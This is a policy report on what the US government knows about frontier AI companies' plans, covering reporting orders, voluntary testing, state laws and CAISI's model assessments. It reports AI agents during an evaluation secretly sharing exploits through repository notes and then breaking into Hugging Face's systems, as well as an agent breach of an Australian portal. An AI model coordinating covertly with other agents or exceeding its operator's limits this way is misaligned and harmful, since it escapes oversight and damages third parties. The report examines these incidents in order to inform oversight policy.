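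Wang also warned in his post that people could lose control of AI that improves itself. OpenAI calls the risks of superintelligence "potentially catastrophic", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Tech Leaders Warn About Superintelligence but Can’t Slow the Race*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that rogue AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, according to CBN News' *'Gambling with Our Lives'*.

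An official can believe one of these statements and reject another. OpenAI could miss its March 2028 target by ten years despite trying to reach it the whole time. If no rogue agents threaten the internet by next autumn, Amodei may have misjudged the danger, but officials would learn little from that about what Anthropic wants to build.

### The reasons people give

Many sceptics think the companies talk about superintelligence to attract investors. A few respondents to the IST survey dismissed AGI for this reason. In September 2026, the Hindustan Times column *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?* accused the leading labs of "advertising" that their models were too dangerous to release. Tech Policy Press' *What Happens When Superintelligence Doesn't Appear in a Few Months* suggests a political motive too, arguing that the people promising superintelligence have clear political goals but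 no clear technology.

The companies did have a financial motive. Business Today's *Machine vs. man* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. But it also reports that the call for a slowdown in September worried investors, many of whom began selling shares, so Amodei's essay was a poor sales pitch if it was meant as one.

Earlier predictions about AI have also failed badly. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a person could do within twenty years. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* compares today's warnings with the Y2K scare, when predictions of a computer apocalypse arguably made a repairable engineering problem seem beyond human control. Failed predictions like these are a good reason to discount the dates companies give. But the Y2K comparison offers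 limited reassurance, because programmers did a great deal of work to fix the problem before the deadline. Sceptical predictions can fail just as badly, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores showed.

Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* objects that AGI is too ill-defined to guide research and distracts from clearer goals. It cites a poll by AAAI, a scientific society for AI, in which 77% of experts prioritised AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over directly pursuing AGI. The poll result shows what researchers want to work on, not how soon they expect AGI. AGI is indeed ill-defined, which makes many forecasts nearly impossible to check. But a company can spend a fortune pursuing a vague goal, and OpenAI's automated researcher is easier to define than superintelligence.

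Other critics worry that talk of superintelligence is a distraction. ITWeb's columnist would rather ask who controls the infrastructure, who checks the outputs and who is accountable, because an unreliable system with too much access can do major harm even if it has no goals of its own. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that talk of AGI makes the technology seem inevitable, which gives governments an excuse to do nothing.

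These concerns are reasonable, but present and distant dangers overlap more than they used to. In March 2025, Time quoted Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, who feared that AI agents might drain bank accounts without anyone's consent. Sixteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, which was both a present harm and a small loss of control.

In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies might be asking for regulation to crush future competitors and warned against "hand-wringing about safety", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, considers an unstoppable AI takeover an overblown risk and thinks "capture and centralized control" of AI is the biggest danger. The risk of capture is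 a reason to write rules carefully, but a company's warning can be true even if the company benefits from it.

Finally, companies' plans are dismissed because superintelligence sounds like science fiction. A 2023 Carnegie Endowment essay called the idea "sci-fi-esque" and described it as a long-standing belief in corners of Silicon Valley that was gaining influence among policymakers. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* later called *AI 2027*, a detailed takeoff scenario, "speculative science fiction". Yet Dean Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, says AI policy has entered its "science fiction" era. How strange an idea sounds is poor evidence about whether it will happen, since in 2023 a story about hundreds of AI agents escaping a test and hacking another company would have sounded like a film plot.

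People who take superintelligence seriously often suggest that psychology explains why others don't. If Anyone Builds It's *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a page from campaigners against superintelligence, suggests that most politicians assume technical people will solve the problem, while some technical people assume governments will. If true, this would explain why officials talk about winning a race without asking whether the winner could control the result. But it is a guess, and the page concedes that policymakers may not have superintelligence in mind when they talk about the race. Psychology could explain belief just as easily, since an official may take superintelligence seriously because impressive colleagues do. It is better to answer the reasons officials give.

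### Is it only marketing?

Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a company is directing its main effort at superintelligence, and the chief executive then says publicly that it is. How much should the official's estimate change?

How strongly a company's statement supports a claim depends on how likely the company would be to make the statement if the claim is true and if it is false. To use invented numbers, the chance might be 95% if the claim is true and still 80% if it is false, because the statement helps with fundraising. An action that requires a sacrifice, which the company might have a 60% chance of taking if the claim is true and only a 15% chance if it is false, would be stronger evidence.

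| Evidence | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | The official's 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | 95% | 80% | about 34% |
| Costly act | 60% | 15% | about 63% |

An example with 1,000 such companies shows why. The claim is true of 300 of them, and 285 of those make the statement. It is false of the other 700, and 560 of those also make the statement. In total, 845 companies make it, and the company the official heard it from is one of these. The claim is true of 285 of the 845, or 34%. Only 285 of the 1,000 companies perform the costly act, and the claim is true of 180 of those, or 63%.

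Sceptics are therefore right that a speech proves very little. But if the speech is only marketing, the official should ignore it and stay at 30%. An official who drops to 5% because "they would say that" is wrongly treating marketing as evidence that the statement is false.

Hearing the same claim repeatedly doesn't add much evidence either. Ten independent statements of this kind would raise the estimate to about 70%, but if one company's need for money explains all ten, the tenth adds almost no evidence.

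A statement can also hurt the company that makes it. Hindustan Times' *AI wars* points out that if the companies do build something that powerful, Washington may insist on controlling it for itself. A company that only wanted to sell chatbots might prefer not to give the government that idea. If such a company would make the statement only 60% of the time, hearing it should raise the official's estimate to about 40%.

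### Which acts count as costly?

A costly act is strong evidence for a company's claim only when the company would be much less likely to do it if the claim were false. Companies and their investors have put more than a trillion dollars into AI infrastructure, according to PJ Media's *AI Executives Believe a Serious 'Incident' Is 'Inevitable'* (2026), but a company that only wanted to sell chatbots would also need a lot of chips.

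How a company uses its chips is better evidence. Chips that run automated research can't serve paying customers at the same time, so a company that gives a large share of its chips to research gives up revenue. OpenAI's reported growth in internal AI coding would be strong evidence if outsiders knew the starting share.

Companies have also held models back, which the two Hindustan Times columns plausibly attribute to a wish to avoid lawsuits and limit liability. A delay can show that a company thinks its model could do serious damage, but it doesn't show that the company is interested in superintelligence, because a company with no such interest would also delay a dangerous model.

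Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale lists "existential risk to humanity" among the company's risk factors. Lawyers routinely list remote risks so that investors can't later complain that nobody told them. The disclosure is therefore probably only slightly better evidence of what the company believes than a speech, even though admitting such a risk could put off investors.

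A resignation is harder to explain as marketing than an executive's statement is. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research on pre-training there and at OpenAI, and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He gave up a job to say this, and it helped neither company. He could still be wrong about what their leaders intend, and a dramatic resignation brings attention to the person who resigns. An official should give his statement more weight than an executive's, but less than the companies' records of how they use their chips and staff.

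### Trying and succeeding

The 63% in the example is the chance that the company is trying to build superintelligence, not the chance that it will succeed. Suppose the official also thinks a company that tries has a 20% chance of succeeding by 2030 (another invented number). The chance that this company tries and succeeds by then is 63% of 20%, or about 13%.

Much of the best scepticism is about the 20%. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport says flatly that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. The September Hindustan Times column gives a more concrete example: Astra drew a schematic of a jet engine for one user, but it did not build the engine, and it might have got stuck at every step of equipping and staffing a factory. The columnist argues that models trained on text lack the tacit knowledge people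 use in physical and social settings, and that shortages of power and chips will also slow progress.

These arguments could be right about factories and still miss the research loop, which involves far more code than metalwork.

Someone who agrees with Newport can still believe that the companies are trying to build superintelligence, and the government needs to know whether they are. A company that tries and fails may automate much of its research along the way, or lose control of agents well short of superintelligent. Newport makes the point in the title that pursuing superintelligence can do harm even if nobody builds it.

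### One name for all AI

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that made this subject harder to discuss. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the full text. The order requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. Under the order, the executive branch also "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting.

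Trump's stated reason for renaming AI "Super Intelligence" was that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes a White House fact sheet, which says the new name conveys what today's systems can really do.

For now, the order gives Super Intelligence the existing legal definition of AI. That definition, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, including spam filters. The order also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days (until 28 November) to propose a new definition to the president. The proposal has to reflect the abilities the order describes, which are those of current frontier systems. A narrower definition might exclude spam filters, but it would still include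 AI that already exists. As Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains, only Congress can change the statutory definition, and the order doesn't specify whether the White House will publish the proposal.

Researchers have used "superintelligence" since the 1990s for machines far more capable than any human, which do not yet exist. Six days before Trump signed the order, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that his country rejected any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence". He was ruling out international control of such machines if he meant the word as researchers do, but opposing a global regulator for chatbots if he meant it as the administration does. His listeners couldn't hear whether the word was capitalized, and MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* printed it in lower case and without a space, so its readers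 couldn't tell the sense from the spelling either.

Common Dreams also had to tell its readers that Wang, in his November warning, did not mean "super intelligence" in Trump's sense, as a name for AI in general. A careful writer can easily clear this up in one sentence, as Common Dreams did, but a hurried aide might summarise the post as "SI is arriving". In federal usage that means only that AI is arriving, so the warning would be lost. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence could likewise be mistaken for a ban on all AI. Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* adds that a reader of a federal report on the risks of "super intelligence" could not tell whether it was about ChatGPT or a hypothetical future system.

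Hype adds to the confusion caused by the order. Contributors to an online discussion, *Why are we giving up on plain "superintelligence" so quickly?*, had already worried that hype was attaching the word to AI that is roughly human-level and uneven. The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* quotes Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, as saying that developers have "every interest" in calling their products super and that the label is "just marketing". If every product is called Super Intelligence, a company's real plan to build superintelligence is easy to mistake for marketing.

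Arnold & Porter point out that the order has no penalties and doesn't bind companies or Congress. But on 8 October Trump posted that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", which might discourage civil servants from using the old term even where the distinction matters. The best solution is to describe what a system would do, because a description like "an automated researcher that can run AI projects without people" means the same thing before and after the order.

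### Did the summer of 2026 change minds?

Attitudes in the administration had begun to change before the summer. By mid-May, Platformer reported that a new frontier model had led officials to reconsider the dangers of AI, so not every later change is a response to the break-in at Hugging Face or to Anthropic's disclosures about its own models.

Still, some leading politicians spoke differently afterwards. In September the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, told reporters that the country needed guardrails so that "we don't have an out-of-control AGI", though he did not want Congress to rush. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called for decisive action to slow development. In November Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, said Congress's top priority should be to rein in the frontier labs, pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

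Trump's views shifted less. When a reporter asked in September whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction, he replied, "No, I don't have any." He said he was worried about losing to China, and that the government could put up guardrails but critics were "bringing up things that won't happen", as CBN News reports. In *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, Sanger and Volz found almost no substantive response in Washington and little agreement that there was much to worry about.

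Two weeks later Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord committing the companies to monitor their models and bring in outside auditors. This went further than "almost no substantive response", but it is voluntary. Some commentators had already dismissed the concern. The September Hindustan Times column said "the vapors are passing", and in October PJ Media described scaring the public as politically and financially profitable.

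Officials' statements deserve the same test as the companies'. A politician risks very little by calling for guardrails when, in one poll, 71% of Americans want stricter ones. Sanders also called for action in November, but he was already among the members who took AGI seriously in January, so his statement is not evidence of a change. Johnson's statement is somewhat better evidence, because he leads House Republicans and their president was dismissing such warnings. A binding law would be much stronger evidence, but in October company executives saw no chance of one passing, according to Axios reporting relayed by PJ Media.

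Even officials who really change their minds about the incidents might still dismiss the companies' plans. They can conclude that AI agents are dangerous hackers, and support much tighter security, while still thinking that superintelligence is a fantasy. Of these politicians, Ansari is the clearest that the companies' goal itself is the problem. To learn how many officials agree with her, IST could survey the same people again and ask separately whether they believe the companies are trying to build superintelligence and whether they expect the companies to succeed.

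## What do AI companies tell the government now?

Most of what federal agencies know about unreleased AI models comes from companies that choose to share it. Since June 2026, the White House's main arrangement for this sharing has covered only how well nearly finished models can hack. Some companies share more, but no federal rule requires them to report which models they plan to train or how much of their research is done by AI.

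### The reporting duty that Trump revoked

For almost fifteen months, the federal government required developers to report on the training of very large AI models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, imposed this duty under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, more than any publicly known model had used at the time. Developers had to tell the government about training that was under way or planned, how they were protecting it, who held the weights, and how the model did in safety tests. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to collect these reports every quarter, but never finalised it.

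Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order's reporting threshold was based on computing power, which can miss progress that comes from better software, and developers didn't have to report how much AI was helping with their research. But they did have to report planned training, so officials could in principle have learned about a model before it existed.

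The voluntary testing agreements outlasted the order. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the centre now called CAISI access to major new models before and after release. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that those three companies signed up in May 2026, and that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. It tests for biological and chemical weapons risks as well as hacking.

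Through these agreements, the government can learn things that a customer could not. The centre says developers often hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed (Avcıoğlu, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, xAI to give US early access to AI models*). Testers can then see abilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide.

Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American frontier lab was now taking part, but that depends on whether Meta counts as one. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that the White House was still pressing Meta to join seven weeks later.

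### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Earlier drafts were stricter. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made government review mandatory, and that a draft Trump abandoned in May would have given the government 90 days with each model.

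The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives officials 60 days to set up the following procedure:

1. The Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. They also need a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
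2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, Pentagon officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property apply.
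4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of essential services.

A developer can decline at every step. The order also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing a model.

The 30 days are a maximum, and they count back from the model's release to partners, not from the day it first works. A company could use a model internally for three months, give the government two days with it and then release it, without breaking any rule in the order.

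### What officials finished, and who takes part

On 3 August, two days after the deadline, the White House said the framework was complete but would not say what was in it. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, so the White House chose to keep the framework private. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said the White House would not share something widely merely because it wasn't classified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft.

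The next day officials went through the framework with a larger group, including Meta and Nvidia. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of the contents, based on sources and other press reports. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. It appears to exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Officials also told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, so the government would learn about a model late even if the company wanted to talk earlier.

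Attending a briefing doesn't commit a company to anything. On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models", but he did not name any participating companies or confirm that any had given the NSA an unreleased model, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). A week later Sam Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra. Neither the government nor the company has to publish a review's results or even disclose that it happened, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public therefore can't count the participating companies from announcements.

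### How voluntary is it?

The government has ways to put pressure on a company that doesn't cooperate, and it used some of them before the framework was ready.

In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that banned foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to disable both models temporarily. The department lifted the controls late that month, after weeks of talks in which Anthropic added cybersecurity safeguards, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). OpenAI let the White House preview GPT-5.6 and limited its first release at the administration's request. Altman told his staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after officials approved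 it.

So a company that declines a "voluntary" review takes a risk. Companies will probably submit more models for government testing than the order's wording suggests. They also have a reason to be careful about what they volunteer, since a company that reports a frightening ability may be unable to sell the model. Juan Londoño, a Cato Institute analyst, worried that the order could let officials use their say over trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic, for example, was suing the Pentagon at the time.

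### What falls outside the order

Under the order, only hacking ability determines whether a model is a covered frontier model. CAISSI's agreements partly make up for this, because the centre also tests for biological and chemical risks, but neither alarming results in those tests nor research ability would make a model covered. In November, OpenAI said GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement, but that finding alone triggered nothing in the order.

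Companies also don't have to describe their training plans. A developer can ask whether a model under development is covered, which reveals that the model exists, and the Congressional Research Service says participating companies may face probing questions about architecture and training data. These exchanges could give officials some useful information, but only about a model that is nearly finished. To understand takeoff, officials need to know what the company will train next.

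During the review, submitted models reportedly stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan, who found this detail, takes it to mean that the company's own staff would have less access while the government tests the model. If so, it would be the first federal limit on internal use that I know of, though voluntary and temporary. But the order also requires protection against insider risk while the government has access, so the phrase could just as easily refer to federal employees.

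Nothing in the order asks how much AI research a company's models are doing.

### GPT-6 Astra: what OpenAI knew and when officials saw it

Astra was an early test of the new framework, since OpenAI raised the alarm about it within a week of the deadline.

| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | In government |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 August | Astra is still unreleased | The White House says its framework is complete and briefs companies |
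| 7 August | OpenAI says it can't rule out that Astra is Critical for cybersecurity | An official says that month that OpenAI "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay |
| 27 August | Testing continues | Kosiba does not confirm that any company has given the NSA an unreleased model |
| 1 September | OpenAI concludes that Astra is Critical | No published government finding |
| 3 September | Release begins, to a limited set of organisations | Axios publishes Altman's confirmation that the administration reviewed Astra |

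Altman called the review a "productive process" in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), but the article doesn't report when the review began, how long officials had the model or what they found, so it's hard to tell how much the review contributed. If access began after OpenAI's warning of 7 August, officials had the model for at most 27 days before its release. They may have got access before the warning, or had the model for only a few days.

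It also matters which version of Astra officials had, because OpenAI was still testing it and strengthening its safeguards in August. An earlier version would have given officials more time but would have been less like the one customers got.

OpenAI needed 25 days to get from "can't rule out" to a conclusion, even with its own experts and complete access to the model. Thirty days is therefore not much time for government testers to reach an independent view, especially if they also have to check other abilities. The release began two days after OpenAI reached its conclusion, so officials who disagreed would have had very little time to say so.

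The notice of the delay shows the voluntary system working reasonably well. OpenAI told officials about a dangerous ability before it was sure the model had it, and almost a month before release. But OpenAI decided what to tell them and when, and officials couldn't have known whether it had withheld an earlier warning sign.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July intrusion was a harder case because OpenAI did not know at first that its own agents were responsible. Two OpenAI researchers, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, later described its origins in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. Nolan summarises a report of that talk. The July dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and from Fortune.

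| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early May | Agents in an evaluation of an unreleased model struggle with security tasks and begin leaving each other notes in an internal software repository |
| May to July | The notes develop into a kind of message board, where agents share partial exploits and divide up work |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
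| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| Early August | Wallace and Dalton give their talk |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, publish reports |

The victim told the public about the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had done it. OpenAI didn't know this until 20 July, so no reporting rule could have made it identify the agents to the government sooner. It could have given officials two months' warning by reporting the notes in May, if it had noticed them and understood what they might lead to. The researchers traced the incident back to May only afterwards.

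Nolan doesn't say whether or when OpenAI told US agencies about its agents' role. Executive Order 14409 gave OpenAI no deadline for telling them, because it covers access to models before release and has no procedure for reporting an incident like this one.

The delay was much longer in at least one other case. OpenAI told Australia about a breach of the country's Medicare portal 84 days after it happened, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by an executive at the security company Mitiga. He sells security products, so he has some interest in making the problem look bad, but others can check the 84-day figure.

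### The incident practices of October 2026

On 16 October three agencies, CISA, the NSA and NIST, issued ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test highly capable agents. Their guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take and that compromise the limits their operator set. An event can qualify even if it harms no one outside the company. A "near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

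The July intrusion clearly fits the first definition. The notes in May probably fit at least the second, since one of the practices is to limit communication between agents to the channels their operator intended. The definitions are therefore good for early warning. But they exclude actions that result from an outsider's malicious instructions, because the agencies count those as instructed. An official who received only reports of control incidents would not hear about an agent that a hacker had taken over.

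Under the ninth practice, "Notify Government", companies should meet any legal duty to report cyber incidents to CISA, and should voluntarily share information about control incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA, according to the news site The Vanguard USA. Before October, a company that wanted to report a near-miss would have had to decide for itself what counted and whom to call. Companies now have guidance on both. They can still choose not to report near-misses, and they have the least reason to report these because nobody outside the company is likely to find out.

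### An accord with reports that stop at the boardroom

The White House accord of 29 September might sound like another source of information for the government. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it with Trump, and it commits each company to four layers of checks:

- Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during both training and deployment.
- An internal team that makes sure those controls work.
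- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- A committee of independent directors that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord's published wording, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), is usefully broader than Executive Order 14409 because it covers training. But none of its four layers includes a report to the government. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and sets no common method of testing. If an auditor found that a company had lost track of its agents, the auditor could satisfy the accord by telling the company's directors, without informing any government official.

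The accord may still create new information that Congress or an agency could later ask to see. The signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

### What California and New York require

Companies have binding duties to disclose information to states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and release a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, every three months by default, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

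An emergency office in California has a legal right to these summaries, but no federal agency does. The summaries may not contain much. Charnock and colleagues noted that the law doesn't specify what they should include, so a company could write only that it assessed the risk and found it low.

California also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the law's narrow definition, loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and other harms count only if they are catastrophic. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably have to qualify under a different part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls and in doing so shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether it meets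 that test. If it did qualify, OpenAI's deadline would have been 4 August, 15 days after it identified its agents.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline for reporting a safety incident to 72 hours. It also sets up an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. California may pass incident reports on to the federal government but doesn't have to, so federal officials could still learn about an incident from news reports.

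### The case for keeping it voluntary and private

The administration mainly argues for speed. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, wants to secure and deploy advanced AI quickly without a "top-down regulatory regime" that treats every company the same, according to MeriTalk's *Cairncross*. His argument about timing has some merit, since officials finished the federal framework two months after Trump signed the order, whereas New York's law takes effect more than a year after its governor signed it.

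Companies can also be more willing to share information if the government keeps it private. A company might refuse to hand over a model that has no safeguards, or to explain how the model was trained, if competitors could read the results. Some information is also dangerous to publish. If the NSA revealed exactly how it measures hacking ability, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and attackers would learn which abilities worry the government most.

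The best example of the government acting on important information volunteered by AI companies came in December. The NSA announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption systems. According to WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*, government agencies consulted companies, concluded that there was no immediate and widespread threat, and urged organisations to move to newer standards. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, brought its own deadline forward from 2029 to 2027.

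But they had good reason to volunteer it, since they rely on encryption too and the NSA knows the subject better than almost anyone. A company whose AI had just doubled the speed of its research would have less reason to tell the government, because it could lose a commercial advantage and face restrictions.

The arguments for secrecy are also much stronger for the benchmark than for the framework. Publishing the names of participating companies, or the number of days officials had with Astra, wouldn't help anyone attack a computer. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticized the secrecy in a post Nolan quotes: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants less regulation and rarely agrees with the group, also objects to the secrecy because he thinks officials are building a licensing system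 in private.

### One agency sets the standard and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert who could catch a mistake. If the standard were badly designed, the NSA could apply it correctly and still miss a dangerous model.

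The order's wording is less clear than this criticism suggests. Three departments jointly develop the benchmark and determine the threshold, but the order then gives "such a determination" to the NSA director. That could mean the threshold, the decision on each model, or both. The criticism still mostly holds, because on any of these readings the NSA has a large part in setting and applying the standard, and the other officials must be consulted but have no veto.

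The Federation wants the Pentagon to appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure facilities and suitable staff, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, since a hospital or power company currently has no way to tell whether it qualifies.

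Both proposals seem sensible, and neither would require the government to reveal the benchmark. But the assessors would be less independent than they sound, because the Pentagon both oversees the NSA and pays them. They could probably catch a technical error but might hesitate to say publicly that their sponsor had made one. They would also add time to a review that may last no more than 30 days, unless they checked the benchmark in advance and left the NSA to run it on each model.

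## Who in the government can test what the companies say?

CAISI, a small centre in the Commerce Department, is the government's main tester of frontier AI. Its staff can check much of what a company says about a finished model, and in July 2026 their results contradicted a Chinese company's claims about its model. But the assessments they published that summer didn't measure how well a model can do AI research, and the White House has been taking more control of their work.

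### One centre, three names

The Commerce Department opened the centre under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In 2024 the institute and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's o1 before their release. UK AISI published the o1 results that December.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Commerce Department complained that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", as ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* reports. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI, none of which mentioned safety by name. The first was the spread of AI through the US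 economy.

The centre's work seems to have changed less than its name. Two people familiar with it said in July 2026 that it was still testing frontier models as it had under Biden, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. It got its third name that autumn, after Trump's order replacing "AI" with "SI". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a mission that includes leading unclassified tests of what commercial systems can do and looking for backdoors in foreign ones.

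### Testing GLM-5.2

On 16 June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the government's testers downloaded the weights and ran the model on cloud servers they controlled, so they needed neither Z.ai's permission nor its service. They first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that they had set the model up properly.

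For comparison, they tested three American models through cloud services, with the filters around the models switched off. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (private) | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
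| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | Solve advanced school mathematics problems | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in capability. But the centre's testers found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private benchmark the centre wrote itself. An official who saw only the science and mathematics scores would have thought GLM-5.2 had caught up.

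GLM-5.2 may have seen some of the public questions in training, but that can't be the whole explanation, because ExploitBench is public too and shows a wide gap. The science and mathematics tests are probably too easy now to separate the best models.

To compare models over time, the centre uses item response theory, a method developed for human exams. It gives each model one number for ability and each task one number for difficulty. The chance of success then depends only on the difference between them:

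P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

On the centre's charts, 400 extra points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points above it has odds of 10 to 1 and solves the task about 91% of the time.

On this scale, GLM-5.2 was about level with GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. In hacking, it was about level with Opus 4.6, which was released four months before GLM-5.2. Officials needed this kind of estimate when DeepSeek surprised them in January 2025. However, the estimate leaves out any stronger models that American companies were using internally.

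A single number can also hide uneven abilities. A model that was ordinary at most tasks but exceptional at AI research would look ordinary on the chart.

### What the tests could not show

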